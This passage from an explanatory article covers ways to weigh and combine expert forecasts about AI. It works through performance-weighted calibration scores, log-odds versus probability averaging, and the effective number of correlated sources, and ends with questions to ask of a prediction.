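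The organisers then calculate two scores. Statistical accuracy is the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as hers if her stated probabilities were right. Informativeness measures how narrow her ranges are, since an expert who always answered "between zero and a billion" would rarely be wrong and never be useful. An expert's weight is proportional to the two scores multiplied together:

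Weight ∝ statistical accuracy × informativeness

The organisers can also set a minimum accuracy and give no weight to anyone below it. The table shows informativeness values for three imaginary experts.

| Expert | True values below low / low to middle / middle to high / above high | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 / 8 / 9 / 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 56% |
| B | 2 / 10 / 6 / 2 | 0.43 | 1.5 | 44% |
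| C | 5 / 5 / 5 / 5 | 0.0001 | 3.0 | Less than 0.1% |

Expert C sounds the most precise, but half of the true values fell outside her ranges, so her forecasts have almost no influence.

Cooke and colleagues reviewed 49 studies, in which 530 experts had answered 580 calibration questions. They repeatedly weighted the experts by their performance on about 80% of a study's questions and tested the weights on the rest. These weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The performance-weighted forecasts had narrower ranges but slightly lower statistical accuracy.

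To test whether the best experts had been lucky, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences between experts, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three studies, but it did so in 20.

Much of the benefit came from asking experts for ranges, which anyone can do even without testing them. When Cooke and colleagues averaged only the experts' middle numbers, as a journalist might average best guesses, the typical error was 1.65 times as large as with performance weights. When they used the full ranges but weighted everyone equally, it was about 1.13 times as large.

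These results come from the method's inventor and mostly use the method's own scores. Colson and Cooke (2017) acknowledge in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that a true test on the target questions is rarely possible. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, seven of the experts could each get either no weight or all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, so few newspapers are likely to adopt it.

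### Calibration questions for AI

People who disagree about AI could take the same kind of test. Cooke's studies averaged about 12 calibration questions each. For a capability forecast, a dozen questions might include:

- the best score on a named benchmark in six months' time
- the longest time horizon on METR's chart at the end of the year, at an 80% success rate
- the price of the cheapest model that matches today's best score on a given test.

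For an effect forecast, organisers would need questions such as how many people call centres will employ in the next official figures, or what share of firms will say they use AI in the next survey. They should score the two sets separately, because people can be good at one and bad at the other. The volunteers who answered AI Digest's survey, for example, predicted benchmarks well but revenue badly.

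Organisers should also leave out questions about a participant's own company, and choose questions similar to the forecast they want to weigh. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on forecasts over a few years was almost unrelated to their views on catastrophe by 2100, so organisers can't use a dozen benchmark questions to decide whose forecast for 2045 deserves more weight.

A reader can't make a chief executive take a test, but a journalist could send the same ten questions to everyone she quotes on AI and publish their answers, noting who refused.

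### Combining four forecasts

Suppose four people estimate the chance that a model will settle nine in ten airline complaints in a standard test by the end of 2028. The model builder gives 70%, the product builder 50%, the commentator 10% and the forecaster 30%. One way to combine these is to average their log-odds. For a probability p:

Log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and probabilities of 70% and 30% are equally far from zero on opposite sides. To combine the forecasts, multiply each person's log-odds by their weight, add the results to get a total L, and turn it back into a probability:

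p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L))

With equal weights, L is (0.85 + 0 − 2.20 − 0.85) ÷ 4, or −0.55, which gives 37%. The table also shows two other sets of weights.

| Person | Forecast | Log-odds | Equal weights | Weights for a capability question | Weights for an effect question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model builder | 70% | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Product builder | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Commentator | 10% | −2.20 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
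| Forecaster | 30% | −0.85 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Combined** | | | **37%** | **44.5%** | **33%** |

The weights are illustrative, and no study has measured what they should be. The capability weights favour the model builder, who knows how training works, and the forecaster, who is used to putting probabilities on events. But those two forecasts cancel out exactly and the product builder's 50% has no effect, so the rise from 37% to 44.5% comes entirely from giving the commentator less weight. This kind of check is worth doing before arguing about weights, because some of them may not matter.

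The last column shows the result if the four gave the same numbers for an effect question, such as whether call centres will employ a third fewer people. The model builder's experience is less relevant there, and the product builder has at least seen how customers react. Adding a labour economist to the panel would help more than any change to the weights.

Some people prefer to average the probabilities instead of the log-odds, which gives 40% with equal weights and 46% with the capability weights. The choice matters more when a forecast is extreme. If the commentator said 0.1% instead of 10%, the equal-weight log-odds average would fall from 37% to 15%, but the ordinary average would fall only from 40% to 37.5%. Averaging log-odds therefore gives a lot of influence to anyone who claims to be nearly certain, as many commentators do.

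*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give an event a 10% and a 1% chance. Averaging the log odds gives about 3%, and averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%. If one expert is right and the reader has no idea which, 5.5% is the correct answer. Averaging log odds makes more sense if both experts have useful but incomplete evidence. With either method, a reader can limit the effect of overconfident forecasts by treating any forecast below 1% as 1%, unless the forecaster's record justifies more confidence.

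### Why ten colleagues are fewer than two witnesses

Goldman used probability theory to show when a second expert's agreement is further evidence. Suppose a model builder is four times as likely to predict success for a project that will succeed as for one that will fail. If a project had a 50% chance of success beforehand, her prediction that it will succeed raises the chance to 80%. If an equally good colleague independently made the same prediction, the chance would rise to 94%.

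If a colleague merely copies her, his agreement leaves it at 80%, even though he is right as often as she is. The same is true if he copies her only some of the time, as long as he is no more likely to do so when she is right. But if he listens to her reasons, looks for flaws and would have caught some of her mistakes, his agreement adds some evidence even though they talked.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same problem for numerical estimates. They showed that a group of sources with related errors is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n people are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Then:

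Effective number of sources = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from comparing variances. If each person's error has variance v, the average error of m independent people has variance v ÷ m, and the average error of n people whose errors have pairwise correlation r has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

Ten colleagues whose judgements have a correlation of 0.6 count as 10 ÷ 6.4, or about 1.6 independent people. Asking more colleagues hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. Three people from different backgrounds, whose judgements have a correlation of 0.1, count as 2.5.

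Adjusting for correlated errors can change a conclusion. Suppose ten model builders from one laboratory all say 70%, while the other three people in the example keep their forecasts. Averaging the log-odds gives 60% if all 13 people count equally, but 41% if the ten count as 1.6 people. By the same formula, the 22 authors who warned of an intelligence explosion count as 1.6 people if the correlation between their errors is 0.6, and as three if it is 0.3.

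Nobody knows r, the correlation between errors, for AI researchers. Levy points out that scientists have good reasons to rely on one another, and that an outsider can't easily tell when they do so too much. Researchers could estimate r from past forecasts by measuring how much colleagues tended to err in the same direction. Until then, a reader can try a low value and a high one and see whether the answer changes much.

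### Whether to defer at all

Some people who think about AI for a living argue that their colleagues defer too much. If everyone adopts the average forecast, the average soon consists mostly of copies, and one mistake can spread through the whole group. Suppose 101 people each independently have a 60% chance of judging a question correctly. If they all vote on their own judgement, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the other 100 copy the first person, the vote will be unanimous but right only 60% of the time.

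Someone who copies a forecast date for general AI without learning the reasons behind it also can't tell whether a new model should change that date. Deference still requires judgement, because a person has to choose whether to defer to superforecasters, professors or laboratory staff, and these groups give different answers.

Most readers have no realistic alternative to deferring to experts. They can't test a scaling law themselves, and jobs and families leave them little time to study the evidence. Someone who rejects the experts and tries to think it through alone will probably end up deferring to a less carefully chosen source, such as the last persuasive podcast they heard. Disagreement among experts is a reason to be less sure of any of them, but it doesn't make an amateur's guess more accurate.

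Each side is right about a different task. When a survey or a colleague asks for an opinion, people help the group most by giving their own judgement, even if it is rough, because a copied answer adds no new information. When they have to make a decision, such as whether to retrain for another job, they should usually act on several people's combined forecasts. It helps to keep their own estimate separate from the combined one, and to say which they are giving.

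People who can assess part of the argument should do so, as the model builders who corrected the 2020 scaling law did. Most readers can't run scaling experiments, but they can check a quoted figure or look up how a graph's measure is defined.

### Questions to ask of a prediction

- What would have to happen, and by when, for the prediction to be right?
- Is it about what a model will be able to do, or about how people will use it and what will change as a result?
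- What work has the person done that bears on this particular claim, and how recently?
- How well did the person do on similar questions, compared with other people who answered the same ones?
- How would making this prediction help or hurt the person?
- If other people agree, did they reach that view separately?
- Can someone outside the person's company check the reasons?
- What result in the next year would make the person less confident?
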